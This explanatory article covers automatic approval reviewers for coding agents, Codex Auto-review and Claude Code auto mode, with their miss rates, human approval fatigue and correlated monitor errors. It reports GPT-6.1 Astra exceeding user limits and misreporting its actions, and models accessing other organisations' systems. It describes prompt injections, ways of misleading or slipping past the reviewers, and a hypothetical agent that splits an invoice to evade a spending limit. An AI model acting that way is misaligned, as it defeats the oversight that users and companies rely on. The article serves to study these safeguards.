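
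OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer examined the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three. Overall, OpenAI found that sessions stopped for approval about 200 times less often.

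Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without any review. A classifier, which is itself a Claude model, checks most other actions in up to two passes. The quick first pass outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking, so it flags 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second pass reasons about the flagged actions, which cuts the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4%, but also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of real cases.

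At 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 of 10,000 actions. Each wrong block leads to a retry instead of interrupting the user, because the agent gets the reason for the refusal and looks for another route. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. It also keeps out *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads, such as a line in a hotel invoice telling the agent to pay another account. But a reviewer that checks whether a claim is correct has to see the receipt, so the expense company may need separate checks for whether an action is authorised and whether it is correct.

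These systems have spread quickly. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. However, automatic review adds usage. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user reports that the reviewer accounted for far more turns than the models the team had selected.

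### How much do automatic approvers miss?

Published miss rates for these approvers vary widely, and most come from the companies that sell the products. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test of auto mode, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the test's main result. The table's data on clearly dangerous commands comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

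| Product | Tested by | What the approver had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | Invented prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | Invented actions beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 17% |
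| Claude Code | Ji and colleagues | Risky actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |

The approvers do best when an action is plainly harmful, and much worse when whether it is allowed depends on what the user meant. In most of the real cases it missed, Anthropic's classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Machine Heart adds that many risky changes in Ji and colleagues' test were file edits, which never reached the classifier.

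The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. OpenAI found that testers could mislead Auto-review. It warns that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless or do harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

The model can matter more than the check in stopping prompt injections. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But auto mode could add little, because only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable, and Codex's Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on it from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison (2026), a developer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents, wanted more independent confirmation of the Claude results.

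### People miss things too

Part of the case for automatic approval is that people do the same job badly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, but the decline over a session looks like ordinary fatigue.

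A company might hope that people and automatic checks would cover for each other. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the events that two checks miss the same error, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)$$

The value of a second check depends on how many of the errors missed by the first it catches. In Anthropic's study, auto mode let through 116 commands, and the testers blocked six of them (5%), compared with 13.6% overall. Putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

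Model reviewers can share mistakes for the same reason, especially if they read the same evidence. Three reviewers who all trust a forged hotel invoice are little better than one. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

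People can also be confident without good reason. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt sure of the result but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific change.

Companies can use people's attention better by asking for it less often. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A manager who sees one summary of a week's unusual expense claims may likewise do more good than one who approves 50 taxi fares one at a time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

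### Capability doesn't keep an agent within its scope

Checks on authority matter even for very capable agents, because a model can get better at finishing tasks while getting worse at respecting limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at complex tasks but was worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026) adds in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

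Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and having it push through obstacles. OpenAI had been trying to make models less likely to stop before finishing a task. But a refused permission is also an obstacle to finishing the task. Trębacz and colleagues give this as a reason for having a separate agent make approval decisions.

A more capable agent isn't necessarily less obedient. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, outperforms its predecessor and is more likely to stay within scope. Developers therefore have to measure capability and obedience separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this, and its section on obeying restrictions includes tests of whether the model respects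 Auto-review.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after working on stronger safeguards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported security incidents in which models being tested accessed other organisations' systems.

Suppose the company gives its general-purpose expense agent the filing tool, which has a €200 limit and requires totals to match receipts, and replaces the employee's approvals with an automatic reviewer. An employee submits a €300 hotel bill. A capable, persistent agent might email the hotel and ask for two €150 invoices. The email looks harmless, both totals match their receipts, and neither claim needs a manager's approval. To stop this, the company would need a rule that applies the limit to the combined claims for a stay.
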